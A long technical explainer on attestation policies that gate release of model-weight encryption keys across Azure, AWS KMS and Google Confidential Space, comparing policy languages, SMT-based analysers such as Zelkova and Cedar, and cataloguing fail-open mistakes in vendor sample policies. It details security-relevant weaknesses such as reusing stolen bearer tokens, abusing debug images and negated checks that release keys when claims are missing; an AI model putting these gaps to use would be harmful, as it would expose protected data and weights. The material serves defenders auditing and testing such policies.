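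Neither line names a container. That check is in the permissions on the key, so a reviewer has to read both. The guide also doesn't restrict who operates the machine. A stranger who can obtain the container image and the encrypted weights could run the approved workload in a project of their own. For a model server, a stricter condition might add:

```
  && assertion.submods.gce.project_id == 'model-hosting'
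  && size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
  && size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
  && assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == 'ON'
```

The two lines with `size` reject a machine if its operator has changed the container's command or environment variables, changes that don't affect the image hash. The lines come from Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, but Google's sample token has neither field, so the company should test them with a real token. The last line excludes `DEVTOOLS`, a GPU mode that behaves like the protected mode but with the protections disabled. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* cautions that `cc_mode` describes only the GPU's driver. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine, an H100, so it can't run models that need several.

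### A credential that works elsewhere

The access token isn't bound to the workload, so anyone who copies it can use it. The same is true of the attestation token that the workload exchanges for it. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Confidential Space in spring 2025, and Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) report testing this in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*. They couldn't log in to a production machine, so they built a container that leaked its own attestation token. They sent that token to the Security Token Service from a computer outside Google Cloud and received an access token of type "Bearer", valid for another 51 minutes. They add that, in the set-up from Google's guide, a thief might also use the access token to obtain a token for an account with permission to decrypt.

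Pey and colleagues rated the finding as informational, the lowest level, because an attacker must first get a token out of the machine. They recommend accepting a token only from the IP address of the machine that received it. That would stop an attacker who uses a stolen token from another address, but not one who can send traffic through the machine's address. Google's current list of claims has no field for a workload's public key, so Cloud KMS has no wrapping key with which to encrypt its response.

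| What a thief copies | What the thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| A wrapped reply from AWS | Nothing without the enclave's private key |
| A wrapped reply and the enclave's private key | Recover the secret in that reply |
| A Google attestation token | Obtain an access token from any computer |
| A Google access token | Decrypt any data that the identity may decrypt, until the token expires |

A token is easiest to steal on Google's debug image, because the operator can log in to it. The container has the same hash there as on the production image. The condition on `STABLE` protects the key, since debug images have no support attributes, but Google's guide tells developers to remove that condition while debugging. An operator could then run the approved container on the debug image, copy its token, and decrypt the real data. Debugging should therefore use a separate pool and a key that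 protects only test data.

Workloads in Confidential Space can also use keys in AWS by exchanging an attestation token for the credentials of an AWS role. This method lacks the protection that AWS gives its own enclaves, because a request with role credentials contains no Nitro document and KMS returns the data key unwrapped. Pey and colleagues found no control that would stop a role from accepting debug images if its trust policy doesn't check for `STABLE`.

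A company that runs its own key broker can avoid bearer credentials. Google Cloud recommends that the workload request a token whose nonce is derived from the secret material of its TLS connection to the broker. The broker calculates the same value and rejects a token that came through any other connection. The workload could also put the hash of a wrapping key into one of the token's six nonce fields, and the broker could then encrypt its answer with that key, as AWS does.

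### Using a key and releasing it

Azure's Secure Key Release gives the workload the key itself, while AWS and Google Cloud keep the key in the service and use it at the workload's request. The difference matters less if one data key protects all the weights, because a single `Decrypt` call lets the enclave read them from then on. If each model has its own data key, the enclave must make a separate request for each, and KMS applies the policy every time. AWS also records the attestation document's measurements in its CloudTrail logs, whereas a workload that holds a released key can use it without leaving a record in the key service.

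| | Azure Secure Key Release | AWS KMS | Google Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the workload receives | The key from the HSM | A data key or other small secret, wrapped | Decrypted data, obtained with an access token |
| What it can still read after the policy changes | Everything encrypted under that key, including later files | Whatever its data keys open | Whatever it has decrypted, and possibly more until the access token expires |
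| What protects new data | A new key | The stricter key policy, if the company uses new data keys | Removing the workload's permission on the key |

AWS customers can replace an enclave image as they would a reference value, by listing the old and new hashes together during the change. Once the deletion of the old hash takes effect, KMS refuses further requests from the old image, because the enclave has no token that could remain valid after the policy changes. In Google Cloud, an owner who removes the permission on the key also stops workloads that already have an access token, because Cloud KMS checks that permission at each request. A stricter condition in the pool affects only later token exchanges.

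Google can also withdraw approval without the customer editing anything. It does this by removing the `STABLE` attribute from an image found to have a critical vulnerability. From April 2027, it will also remove the attribute routinely when an image's support ends, about six months after release. A workload running on that image will then fail the condition once the launcher fetches its next hourly token. Google advises against requiring `LATEST` for long-running workloads, because an image loses that attribute after about a month.

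Disabling the key stops every workload that uses it, including the legitimate ones. In AWS, the change usually takes effect within seconds but can take minutes, and Containment Chamber advises administrators to treat the key as active until a test request fails. Deleting the key is no quicker, because AWS imposes a waiting period of at least seven days.

None of these measures takes back a secret that a workload already has. Restarting the company's machines clears the data keys from their memory and forces them to request the keys again under the new policy, but an attacker who copied a data key can still open any file encrypted with it. Re-encrypting the weights with a new data key helps only if the attacker has not yet copied the old file.

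## How much can each policy language express, and which policies can be checked in advance?

Customers of the services described so far write their rules in Rego, Azure's claim rules, the Secure Key Release grammar, AWS's policy language or Google's CEL. A company that rents machines from several providers needs to know whether it can express the same requirement in each language. It also wants to know which machines a policy will accept before using it to protect a real key, which tends to be harder to determine in more expressive languages.

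### One requirement in five languages

Suppose the company with the model weights releases its key only if four things are true: the launch measurement is `91eb` or `a4c7`, debugging is off, the firmware's security version is at least 3, and the measurements of all eight GPUs match. The examples below use short invented claim names, except for AWS, which fixes the names. Rego can state the whole requirement:

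```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.launch in {"91eb", "a4c7"}
    input.debug == false
    input.svn >= 3
    count(input.gpus) == 8
    every gpu in input.gpus { gpu.measres == "success" }
}
```

Azure's claim rules come close, if the service supplies one `gpu` claim for each GPU:

```
version=1.0;
authorizationrules
{
    [type=="gpu", value!="success", issuer=="AttestationService"] => deny();
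    [type=="launch", value=="91eb", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => add(type="launch-ok", value=true);
    [type=="launch", value=="a4c7", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => add(type="launch-ok", value=true);
    [type=="launch-ok", value==true, issuer=="AttestationPolicy"] &&
    [type=="debug", value==false, issuer=="AttestationService"] &&
    [type=="svn", value>=3, issuer=="AttestationService"] &&
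    [type=="gpu", value=="success", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => permit();
};
issuancerules { };
```

Two rules create the same claim, `launch-ok`, because the language has no "or". It also has no "every", so the policy denies any machine with a failed GPU and requires at least one GPU that passed. The language can't count, so a machine that reports one passing GPU and leaves out the other seven gets a token. Claim rules can compare two claims, which the Secure Key Release grammar can't. In one of Microsoft's examples, the operating system name that the client supplies must equal the name that the service found.

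A release policy in Azure Key Vault needs more help from the verifier:

```
{"version": "1.0.0", "anyOf": [{
  "authority": "ISSUER",
  "allOf": [
    {"anyOf": [{"claim": "launch", "equals": "91eb"},
               {"claim": "launch", "equals": "a4c7"}]},
    {"claim": "debug", "equals": false},
    {"anyOf": [{"claim": "svn", "equals": 3},
               {"claim": "svn", "equals": 4}]},
    {"claim": "gpus-ok", "equals": true}
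  ]
}]}
```

The grammar has no way to test the items in a list, so the verifier has to compute `gpus-ok`. Because `equals` is the only dependable comparison, the policy has to list each acceptable version, and somebody has to add version 5 when it appears. The verifier could compute a `version-ok` claim too, but every claim it computes moves part of the decision to whoever controls the verifier's policy.

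In AWS, the condition for an enclave can list both measurements as alternatives:

```
"Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": ["91eb", "a4c7"]
}}
```

This also rules out debugging, because debug enclaves report zeros. An AWS policy can't enforce the other two parts. AWS's language can compare numbers, but the condition keys for attestation hold only hashes, and KMS doesn't accept a document from another verifier that could supply the missing information. On a server with NitroTPM, the company could put the missing checks into the machine image, in a startup program that stops if a GPU fails a check. The image's hash would then cover the checks, but a reviewer would have to read a program instead of a policy.

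CEL can state everything, like Rego:

```
assertion.launch in ['91eb', 'a4c7']
  && assertion.debug == false
  && assertion.svn >= 3
  && size(assertion.gpus) == 8
  && assertion.gpus.all(g, g.measres == 'success')
```

Google designed CEL for short conditions inside other programs. Authors can apply an expression to each item of an existing list, but they can't define new rules or write open-ended loops, so evaluation always ends. A missing field causes an error, and negating the expression with `!` still gives an error, whereas Rego's `not` would give true. An "or" with an error on one side still succeeds if the other side is true. Services that embed CEL can restrict its functions, so the company should test whether its own identity pool accepts `all`. It would also need a verifier other than Google's for the GPUs, because Confidential Space supports only one GPU and describes only that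 GPU's driver.

| Requirement | Rego | Azure claim rules | Secure Key Release | AWS KMS conditions | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two launch measurements | Yes | Yes, with two rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debugging off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the zeros | Yes |
| Version at least 3 | Yes | Yes | As a list of versions, or through a claim the verifier computes | No | Yes |
| All eight GPUs match | Yes | Rejects any reported failure, but can't count GPUs | Only through a claim the verifier computes | No | Yes |

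### Lists and general rules

The Secure Key Release version is verbose, but a reviewer can quickly see what it accepts. An ordinary text comparison can also show that a new policy is at least as strict as the old one. If each policy consists of one list of approved values per claim, this is true whenever each new list is a subset of the old list for the same claim.

If every condition is an `equals`, deleting a claim from the token can also never turn a refusal into a release. Rego's `not` and `every` break this guarantee, as do AWS's negated comparisons. For example, an `every` check over a list of GPUs will pass if the failed GPU is deleted from the list, so the Rego and CEL versions count the GPUs first.

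The drawback is maintenance. Suppose the company approves three kernels, four firmware versions and two GPU drivers. Three separate lists would hold nine values but accept 24 combinations, some of which nobody has tested. A policy that accepts only tested combinations needs an entry for each one. If Key Vault rejects nested conditions, as its older documentation implies, the two measurements and two versions above need four entries, and adding a third version raises that to six.

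The rule `svn >= 3` never needs that edit, but it also accepts version 9, which nobody has examined yet. If the maker finds a flaw in version 5 alone, the author has to add an exception. Some requirements can't be written as a list of fixed values, such as the rule that eight GPUs must have eight different identifiers. The result of such a rule depends on how several claims combine, so a reviewer has to work through cases.

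### A middle course from Intel

The Policy Builder, a command-line program that Intel's *Policy builder tool* (2024) documents, lets an author write a list and produces Rego from it. For the company's TDX machines, the input might be:

```
{"policy": {"composite_appraisal": {"tdx": {
  "tdx_mrtd": ["91eb", "a4c7"],
  "tdx_is_debuggable": false,
  "tdx_seamsvn": 3
}}}}
```

The main part of the output would look like this, in Rego's older syntax:

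```
match_tdx {
    acceptable_values_for_tdx_mrtd := {"91eb", "a4c7"}
    acceptable_values_for_tdx_mrtd[input.tdx.tdx_mrtd]
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.tdx_seamsvn == 3
}
```

The program turns single values into `==` comparisons and lists into sets, so the bracket test correctly checks membership. Its code for TPMs also avoids the mistake with independent underscores. Some keywords expand into longer code, such as `ttl_period: 8`, which becomes four lines that reject a platform more than eight months after the date of its patch level.

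The company's requirement shows the limits. The output accepts only version 3 of the TDX module, because the keyword for a minimum version exists only for SGX. The GPU samples use the deprecated single-GPU format and contain no loop. Intel tells policy authors who need comparisons to write the Rego themselves.

Generated policies also need review. Intel's sample policies for TDX without a GPU require `tdx_is_debuggable` to be true, which would admit only machines in debug mode, and its sample for TDX with a GPU doesn't test for debugging. The JSON for the GPU requires a valid signature on the driver's manifest, but the Rego printed below it doesn't check for one. The error may be in the documentation rather than the program. Either way, a policy author who reads only the JSON would believe that the policy checks the signature.

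### Policies as formulas

A test runs a policy on chosen inputs, whereas an analyser translates the policy into a logical formula in which the claims are unknowns. It then uses a program called an SMT solver to check whether any values satisfy the formula. To find out whether a new policy is at least as strict as the old one, the analyser has the solver search for an input that the new one accepts and the old one refuses. If the solver proves that none exists, the new policy is at least as strict for every possible input.

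Suppose somebody replaces `input.debug == false` with `not input.debug`. With `present` for "the claim exists", the two conditions become:

```
old:  present and debug = false
new:  (not present) or debug = false
```

The solver looks for values that make the second line true and the first false, and finds `present = false`. This value represents a machine without a `debug` claim, a case the policy's author may never have thought to test.

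*RAISE* (2026), a paper on training language models to write access policies, defines three such checks. P is the policy, R is a reference policy that expresses a requirement, and D is the set of requests the check concerns. sem(P) is the set of all requests P accepts.

| Check | Definition | Example for a model key |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | sem(P) ∩ D ⊆ sem(R) | No machine gets the key without a valid signature on its evidence |
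| Floor | sem(R) ∩ D ⊆ sem(P) | The current production servers still get the key |
| Liveness | sem(P) ∩ sem(R) ∩ D ≠ ∅ | At least one machine with GPUs can get the key |

A ceiling check would show that a forged token can produce an affirming status under the EAR draft's sample policy. But a solver treats hashes as arbitrary text. If an author types `91ec` instead of `91eb`, the liveness check still passes, because a machine could have the measurement `91ec`. A floor check against the production server's actual claims would catch the error.

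### Zelkova and AWS key policies

AWS has run a policy analyser called Zelkova in production for more than seven years. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how it works. Zelkova turns each policy statement into a formula over the caller, the operation, the resource and the conditions. It combines these formulas as AWS combines the statements, with denials overriding permissions. Each condition key gets an extra variable for whether it is present, so the analysis also covers requests that lack the key.

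One example is a message queue whose policy uses `ForAllValues`, AWS's nearest equivalent of "every", to restrict the source of messages. If a request has no source, the condition is true, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova flags this policy as open to the world and correctly finds that a nearly identical policy without the prefix is not.

The worst cases are very hard for a solver, mainly because policies can contain text patterns with wildcards. But Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. It returns "unknown" if a policy contains a construct it can't handle or if the solvers time out.

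Users write the requirement as another policy in the same language. For the enclave key from the previous section, whose approved image is `7fb5`, it could be:

```
[{"Effect": "Allow", "Principal": "*", "Resource": "*",
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "7fb5"}}},
 {"Effect": "Allow", "Principal": "*", "Resource": "*",
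  "NotAction": "kms:Decrypt"}]
```

This policy is only an upper bound for the comparison, and nobody should attach it to a key. It allows everything except decryption without the right image. A key policy that still contains AWS's default statement exceeds the bound. However, a policy can stay within the bound and still let someone bypass the image check through `ReEncrypt`, because the bound allows that operation.

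Zelkova should be able to treat a condition on `ImageSha384` as an ordinary text comparison, although Backes and colleagues don't mention attestation conditions. Their encoding covers AWS's full list of comparison operators, and AWS's security team uses Zelkova to scan the policies on its own KMS keys. Its analysis would not account for what software a hash identifies, or for the fact that a value of all zeros means debug mode.

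The default statement also shows why analysing one policy is often not enough, because its effect depends on the account's IAM policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysing each policy separately and combining the answers gets such cases wrong. In its example, the policy on a storage bucket names only an account, so Zelkova concludes that the policy gives a role in that account no access. But a second policy lets the role use the bucket, and AWS allows the request. The paper's tool evaluates the bucket's policy once for the role and once for the role's account.

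To test the model, Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests. The model agreed with AWS's engine on all of them. The tests also showed that AWS's public documentation did not always match the engine, and exposed two gaps that AWS then corrected. The tool's median response time is 182 milliseconds. AWS runs it as an internal service that handles about two million requests a week, and was working on versions for customers.

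*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, describes a simplified version of Zelkova that the speakers built themselves, and argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. That seems right for a key policy with one conditional statement, which is simple enough for anybody to read, but it is less convincing for an account in which any of hundreds of IAM policies could reopen access to the key.

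### Cedar, a language made for analysis

AWS designed Zelkova for a language that already existed. With Cedar, it designed a new language so that an analyser could handle all of it. None of the key services described so far accepts Cedar, but a company could use it in its own key broker. The four-part requirement might read:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"releaseKey", resource)
when {
    ["91eb", "a4c7"].contains(context.launch) &&
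    context.debug == false &&
    context.svn >= 3 &&
    context.gpuResults == ["success"]
};
```

Cedar can't loop over a list, so the broker collects the GPUs' results in a set, and the last line requires that set to contain "success" and nothing else. Sets drop duplicates, so eight successes look the same as one, and the broker has to supply the number of GPUs as another claim.

Cedar has no loops, partly so that its policies can be checked in advance. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that formulas with "for every" over an unlimited collection can leave a solver running until it times out. They kept such formulas out of Cedar's translation, so the solver's problem is always decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer. The translation is also sound and complete, so the analyser neither misses a violation nor reports a false one. On three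 sample applications, checking whether a rewritten policy still allowed the same requests took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source version of the tool for analyzing Cedar policies and demonstrates it on a photo-sharing service. In the example, a developer splits one long rule into three shorter ones that appear to mean the same thing. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive, because a rule that hides private photos now hides them from their owners as well. It can also find rules that have no effect and conditions that no request can satisfy.

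Even in Cedar, a missing claim can lead to the release of a key that should be withheld. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. An ignored `permit` rule grants no access, so that case is safe. But if a `forbid` rule tests a `debug` claim that is absent, the engine ignores that rule too, and the machine the rule should have blocked may get the key. Cedar's validator catches this before deployment if the author has declared the claim as optional, because it rejects any rule that reads an optional value without first checking that it exists.

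An analyser can itself contain mistakes. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small errors in the translation can silently invalidate the results and are hard to find by testing, and offers a framework for proving each new analysis correct. The engine that enforces the policy can also contain mistakes. Cedar's developers compare their engine with a mathematical model on random inputs, and had found nearly two dozen bugs this way by 2024. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) objects that this only samples the engine's behavior, and proposes generating the enforcement code from the specification with a proof that the two agree. It notes that OPA's users simply have to trust the engine.

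### What is possible for Rego

Cutler and colleagues consider it difficult to build an analyser for Rego. Rego is based on Datalog, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of Datalog programs. That result depends on recursion (rules that refer back to themselves), which OPA rejects. Rego is still hard to analyse in general because it combines negation, lists of any length and a large library of functions.

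Most attestation policies use far less than that. They compare named claims with fixed values, and the number of GPUs has a known limit. With eight GPUs, `every` amounts to eight conditions joined by "and", which a solver handles easily. Intel's ban on most functions removes another obstacle. A translator for such policies looks feasible if it represents missing claims and gives `not` the meaning it has in the verifier's version of OPA. It would also have to model the date functions that Intel permits, or restrict the analysis to one fixed time.

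*RegoMender* (2026) collected fixes for faulty Rego policies from 2,847 GitHub repositories and uses several AI agents to repair such faults. It describes current practice as manual debugging with OPA's own checking and testing commands. Research on Cedar can go further by using a solver to check policies that an AI writes. *AutoCedar* (2026) sets the requirements, as policies that people have reviewed, before the model starts writing. The solver then compares the model's policy with them, so the model can't pass by choosing easy tests.

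*Reparo* (2026) also generates policies. With Claude Sonnet 5, its Cedar policies gave the same decision as the originals on 86.5% of 1,450 requests. It couldn't easily make the same comparison for Rego, where authors choose their own input names and two policies may not accept the same request format. *Reparo* also found that 52.7% of 15,131 published Rego policies failed validation, as did 55.7% of Cedar policy statements. Using an analysable language evidently doesn't make authors more careful, although some of these files may have failed only because they were checked without the rest of their projects.

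The broadest comparison of the languages' security is by Trail of Bits, which AWS hired in 2024 to examine Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, a language for relationship-based permissions. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes that study as a list of threats and turns it into 27 test cases. Rego failed 18 of them and Cedar failed four, although some of those results are predictions, not measurements. Rego's failures include the cases on undefined values and their negation, which matter for any attestation policy. Several of its other failures involve network access and similar functions, which Intel's service blocks.

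Teleport advises against using the figures to rank languages, and its own product is one of the four in the table. At least one timing result looks unreliable, since Rego failed with 1,000 sets but passed with 10,000 and 100,000. None of the 27 cases involves attestation evidence.

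## What mistakes do policy authors make, and how are they caught?

Few policy authors have a solver to check their work. They commonly start by copying a sample from a vendor's documentation and changing the values until their own machine passes, so a mistake in a sample can spread to many real policies. A mistake that makes a policy refuse every machine is noticed at the first test, but it pushes the author to loosen the policy until a machine passes, and fixing it can expose a worse mistake it had hidden.

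### Four mistakes in one sample

A sample from Intel should accept a TDX machine if it runs a particular TDX module, the module's security version is 2 or 3, and debugging is off. The main part, slightly shortened, is:

```
seamsvn := [2, 3]

match if {
    "tdx.tdx_mrseam" == "123abc"
    seamsvn[tdx.tdx_seamsvn]
    "tdx.tdx_is_debuggable" == false
}
```

The full sample doesn't parse as printed, because a later part that adds two claims to the token has no comma between them. Even with the comma added, the policy rejects every machine because of its quotation marks. `"tdx.tdx_mrseam"` is a literal string, so it never equals `123abc`, whatever the machine reports. The last line compares another string with false, which can't succeed either.

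Once the author removes the quotation marks, the version line takes effect. It contains the list-position mistake described earlier, so it accepts versions 0 and 1 and refuses 2 and 3. Suppose the author later approves version 4 and changes the list to `[2, 3, 4]`. The list now has an entry at position 2, so a machine with version 2 passes. If the author tests only on that machine, the policy seems to work, but it still accepts versions 0 and 1 and refuses 3 and 4.

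In this sample, the hash in `tdx_mrseam` already restricts the policy to one module, and therefore one version, so the faulty line mostly causes refusals. Checking the module's signer instead of its hash is sensible because the policy then survives updates, but if the author relies on the version line to exclude old modules, the faulty line fails open.

Intel had the same sample on the page in February 2026. By August it had added an example for several GPUs but had not corrected this one.

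### A GPU rule that only a faulty GPU can satisfy

The same page has a sample for a single GPU. It should require the GPU's measurements to match and the list of mismatches to be empty. With `checks` standing for the GPU's detailed results, the rule is:

```
matched_measurements if {
    checks["x-nvidia-gpu-measurements-match"] == false
    count(checks["x-nvidia-mismatch-measurement-records"]) == 0
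}
```

| GPU | Measurements match | Mismatch records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | true | 0 | Refused |
| Altered, with the differences listed | false | 1 or more | Refused |
| Comparison failed without listing a difference | false | 0 | **Accepted** |

In normal use the rule fails closed. The only GPU it could accept is one that failed the comparison in some unusual way. Changing `false` to `true` fixes the rule if a sound GPU's token contains an empty list. If the token omits the list, `count` has no input and the rule still fails, so the author should check a real token before making the change. Intel's sample for a processor and GPU together tests only whether the measurements match, and that test is correct.

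In June 2026, Intel published eight sample policies that use `every` to check each GPU in a list, for example for secure boot or a valid driver manifest, but none of them counts the GPUs. An empty list satisfies `every`, so only the separate check on NVIDIA's overall result could stop a machine that lists no GPUs, and Intel doesn't document what that result would be for an empty list. A more likely case is a server with eight GPUs whose guest sends evidence for one sound GPU and omits the rest. That evidence passes every sample whose expected versions match the GPU.

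Intel's Go and C clients automatically collect evidence from all supported GPUs, so an unmodified guest would not leave any out. The lack of a GPU count therefore matters most if the policy also doesn't check the guest's measurements.

One of the eight has a second gap. Its description says that every GPU has "all measurements matched", but the rule relies on the overall result and never reads `measres`, the claim that records this for each GPU. That works in Intel's example of a failed GPU, where the overall result is false. But Intel also offers a local version of NVIDIA's verifier, and warns that its error handling doesn't yet match the remote service's. With `measres == "success"` added inside the `every` block, the rule no longer depends on the overall result.

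### Values that belong to another machine or another request

According to Intel's *Author a custom policy* (2023), the easiest way to get the expected values for a policy is to attest a known-good machine and copy the claims from its token. That works for measurements, but a token also contains values that should never go into a policy.

In the documentation for Intel's Policy Builder, a sample policy for AMD machines mistakenly requires `sevsnp_reportdata` to equal a fixed value. The guest fills this field with a hash of the nonce and wrapping key, so it should change with every request. The policy therefore rejects all fresh evidence and would accept only a replay of the original report. The tool's samples that require a TDX machine to be in debug mode could have a similar origin, if somebody copied the values from a development machine.

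The AMD sample also exports claims under the wrong names. The exported claim `my_debuggable` contains the report data, a hash stored as text, instead of the debug setting. A key service that requires `my_debuggable == false` would refuse every machine, while one that requires `my_debuggable != true` would accept every machine, including one with debugging on, because the hash is never equal to true. The policy has its own check on debugging, but Intel exports these claims even when the policy fails, so that check doesn't help if the key service doesn't check the list of matched policies.

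Conditions can also disappear during conversion. Intel lists 19 conditions in the tool's GPU example, but the Rego printed below it contains 17. One missing condition is the driver signature check mentioned earlier. The other has a stray apostrophe at the end of its name, which probably explains why the tool didn't recognise it. Each lost condition makes the policy accept more machines, and the page shows no warning. Counting the conditions before and after conversion would quickly reveal the loss.

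A value that was correct when the policy was written can also change meaning later. In Intel's older sample token, the TDX module's version field begins with the bytes 02 and 01, and `tdx_seamsvn` is 2. In the token from June 2026, the field begins with 07 and 01, and `tdx_seamsvn` is 263, or 1 × 256 + 7. The service apparently now combines the two bytes, so the first module's `tdx_seamsvn` would now be 258. An unchanged rule requiring `tdx_seamsvn >= 3` would have refused that module under the old numbering but would accept it under the new one.

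### Names that the token or the key broker doesn't use

Trustee's documentation includes example release policies that grant access to one repository of secrets. In the February 2026 revision by Confidential Containers, these examples define a rule called `allowed`, while the others on the page define `allow`. Rego permits any name, but the key broker queries only one. The page doesn't state which, but it is almost certainly `allow`, because the simplest policies there, which accept or refuse everything, use that name. If so, a policy that defines only `allowed` leaves `allow` undefined, and no guest gets a secret.

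The same mistake fails open if the author starts from the page's first example, which allows everything, and adds the stricter rule below it:

```
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow = true

default allowed = false
allowed if data["resource-path"][1] == "red"
```

The two names don't conflict, so Rego reports no error. `allow` is true for every request, and the line about "red" doesn't change that, even though the file looks like a policy that refuses by default.

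The accompanying text says that last line limits access to certain repositories, but `[1]` is the second part of the path, which is the secret's type. The rule would refuse a guest that asks for `red/key/translator` and would release `production/red/password`. Few people would choose "red" as a type, but the confusion is dangerous with more ordinary names. An author who wants to open a repository called `test` would also open every secret of type `test` in the production repository.

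In the February 2025 revision, Confidential Containers correctly tested position 0, because the path was then a single string that the policy split at the slashes. The path is now a list, so an old policy that still splits it gets no usable path and denies the request.

Another example requires `ear.status.executables` to equal 2. EAR defines no such field, because the value for executables belongs in the trustworthiness vector, so the comparison is undefined and the policy refuses every guest. With the path corrected, the rule would still refuse sound machines under the attestation policy in Red Hat's guide, which gives their executables a 3. The page may have confused the two values, since it explains 2 as approved code during boot only, which is the meaning AR4SI assigns to 3. A rule that accepts either value, `in {2, 3}`, avoids the problem.

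### When `cpu` became `cpu0`

Between the two revisions, the name of the processor's record in the token changed from `cpu` to `cpu0`. How this affects an old policy depends on how its author wrote the test. In the table, `C` stands for `input.submods.cpu`, and the attestation policy marks fake evidence from the sample attester as contraindicated.

| Condition in the old policy | Fake evidence, before | Sound machine, before | Fake evidence, after | Sound machine, after |
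|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not C["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"].sample` | Refused | Released | **Released** | Released |
| `C["ear.status"] != "contraindicated"` | Refused | Released | Refused | Refused |
| `C["ear.status"] == "affirming"` | Refused | Released | Refused | Refused |

The first condition is a natural way to exclude the sample attester. After the renaming, `C` is missing, so `not` succeeds for every request. Anybody who can reach the broker gets the secrets, even from a computer without a TEE. Legitimate workloads still receive theirs, so the upgrade appears to have worked. The other two conditions instead cause an outage, which somebody will investigate.

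The 2026 revision still gives the old location, under `submods.cpu`, for the claims from init-data. A release rule that compares a value there would refuse every guest, and a rule that uses `not` there to block an unwanted class of guest would fail to block it.

### What "not contraindicated" lets through

The 2025 revision recommended releasing secrets only to machines with an affirming status. The policy printed directly below this advice required only that the status was not contraindicated. Under the attestation policy from Red Hat's guide, the difference is large:

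| Machine | Status | `!= "contraindicated"` | `== "affirming"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | Affirming | Released | Released |
| Unregistered kernel | Warning | **Released** | Refused |
| Debugging on | Warning | **Released** | Refused |
| Unregistered TDX module | Contraindicated | Refused | Refused |

A status of "none" also passes the weaker test, so an unregistered kernel gets the key whether it is a harmless new build or one that an attacker changed to send the model weights elsewhere.

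Confidential Containers has since corrected the code, and the 2026 examples require "affirming", although the sentences introducing two of them still describe the old test. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also specifies an affirming policy for both the processor and the GPU.

Correcting a page doesn't fix the policies that people have already copied from it. Kosli's documentation is another case. It warns against allowing a request because a list of objections is empty, but an earlier version presented that rule as the typical way to define `allow`.

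### A correct policy that the service doesn't run

Red Hat's *7.13. Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, part of the guide for version 1.9 of its containers product, tells administrators to put their attestation policy in `default.rego`. By version 1.11 the correct file name was `default_cpu.rego`, but the instructions still gave the old one. Red Hat fixed this as a high-priority documentation bug, according to Red Hat's *[Docs] Fix attestation policy CM in Trustee guides*.

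The bug report doesn't describe what happened to administrators who followed the old instructions. If the service ignores a file with the wrong name, its built-in policy stays in force. Suppose a company's policy marks machines in debug mode as contraindicated, but the built-in policy gives them only a warning. If the company's release policy accepts warnings, these machines would get the key, even though both of the company's files are written as intended.

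A Trustee user had a similar problem on Kubernetes, where a replacement release policy did not take effect when the user deployed the key broker. The user wanted a looser policy for testing, so the broker refused the request. If the user had been replacing a loose default with a strict policy, the same fault would have let the broker release keys that the strict policy forbade. Release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms list a fix in version 0.12.0 for deploying release policies on Kubernetes, which may resolve this problem.

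Even a correctly named file may not take effect immediately. *Configure the Trustee operator*, a workshop guide from confidential-devhub, tells administrators to restart the Trustee deployment after any change to its configuration. Until they do, the broker continues to apply the old policy, even if the new one is stricter.

A policy author can also put a file in the wrong place. In a configuration published by Red Hat, Trustee loads attestation policies from a directory and the release policy from a single file elsewhere. Both kinds use the package name `policy`, so the first line of a file doesn't show which kind it is.

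### Which checks would have found these mistakes

The mistakes have different causes, and each check finds only some of them. In the table, "good evidence" means a request that should succeed, and "bad evidence" means one that should fail.

| Cause | Examples | Test with good evidence | Test with bad evidence | Check of claim names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logic differs from the intention | List positions, missing GPU count | Finds the list error, unless the tested version happens to pass | Finds both, if the tests include old versions and omitted GPUs | No |
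| The expected value is wrong | Fixed report data, debug mode required | Finds both, if the evidence is fresh | Finds the debug error | No |
| The name or path is wrong | `cpu`, `ear.status.executables` | Finds comparisons that now refuse everyone | Finds negated tests that now accept everyone | Yes |
| The required status is too low | "Not contraindicated" | No | Yes | No |
| The service runs another policy | Wrong file name, no restart | Only on the running service | Only on the running service | No |
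| Another rule also grants access | A second AWS statement | No | Yes, with a request that has no evidence | No |

Testing with bad evidence covers the most dangerous cases, and it is the part that authors are most likely to skip, because a policy seems finished once the right machine gets its key. For Trustee, a set of tests for a rule that requires an affirming processor could be:

```
token(name, status) := {"submods": {name: {"ear.status": status}}}

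test_good if allow with input as token("cpu0", "affirming")
test_warning if not allow with input as token("cpu0", "warning")
test_none if not allow with input as token("cpu0", "none")
test_empty if not allow with input as {}
```

The `with` keyword replaces the input for one evaluation. OPA's test command runs every rule whose name begins with `test_` and reports the ones that aren't true. Here `test_warning` catches the mistake in the "not contraindicated" rule, and `test_empty` catches the negated test on the old name.

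A thorough author starts with a token that passes and makes two altered copies for each claim the policy checks, one with the claim changed and one with it deleted. The earlier policy for one TDX processor and one GPU has 14 comparisons, so it needs 28 tests, which a short script can generate. If an altered copy still passes, the policy doesn't enforce its condition on that claim.

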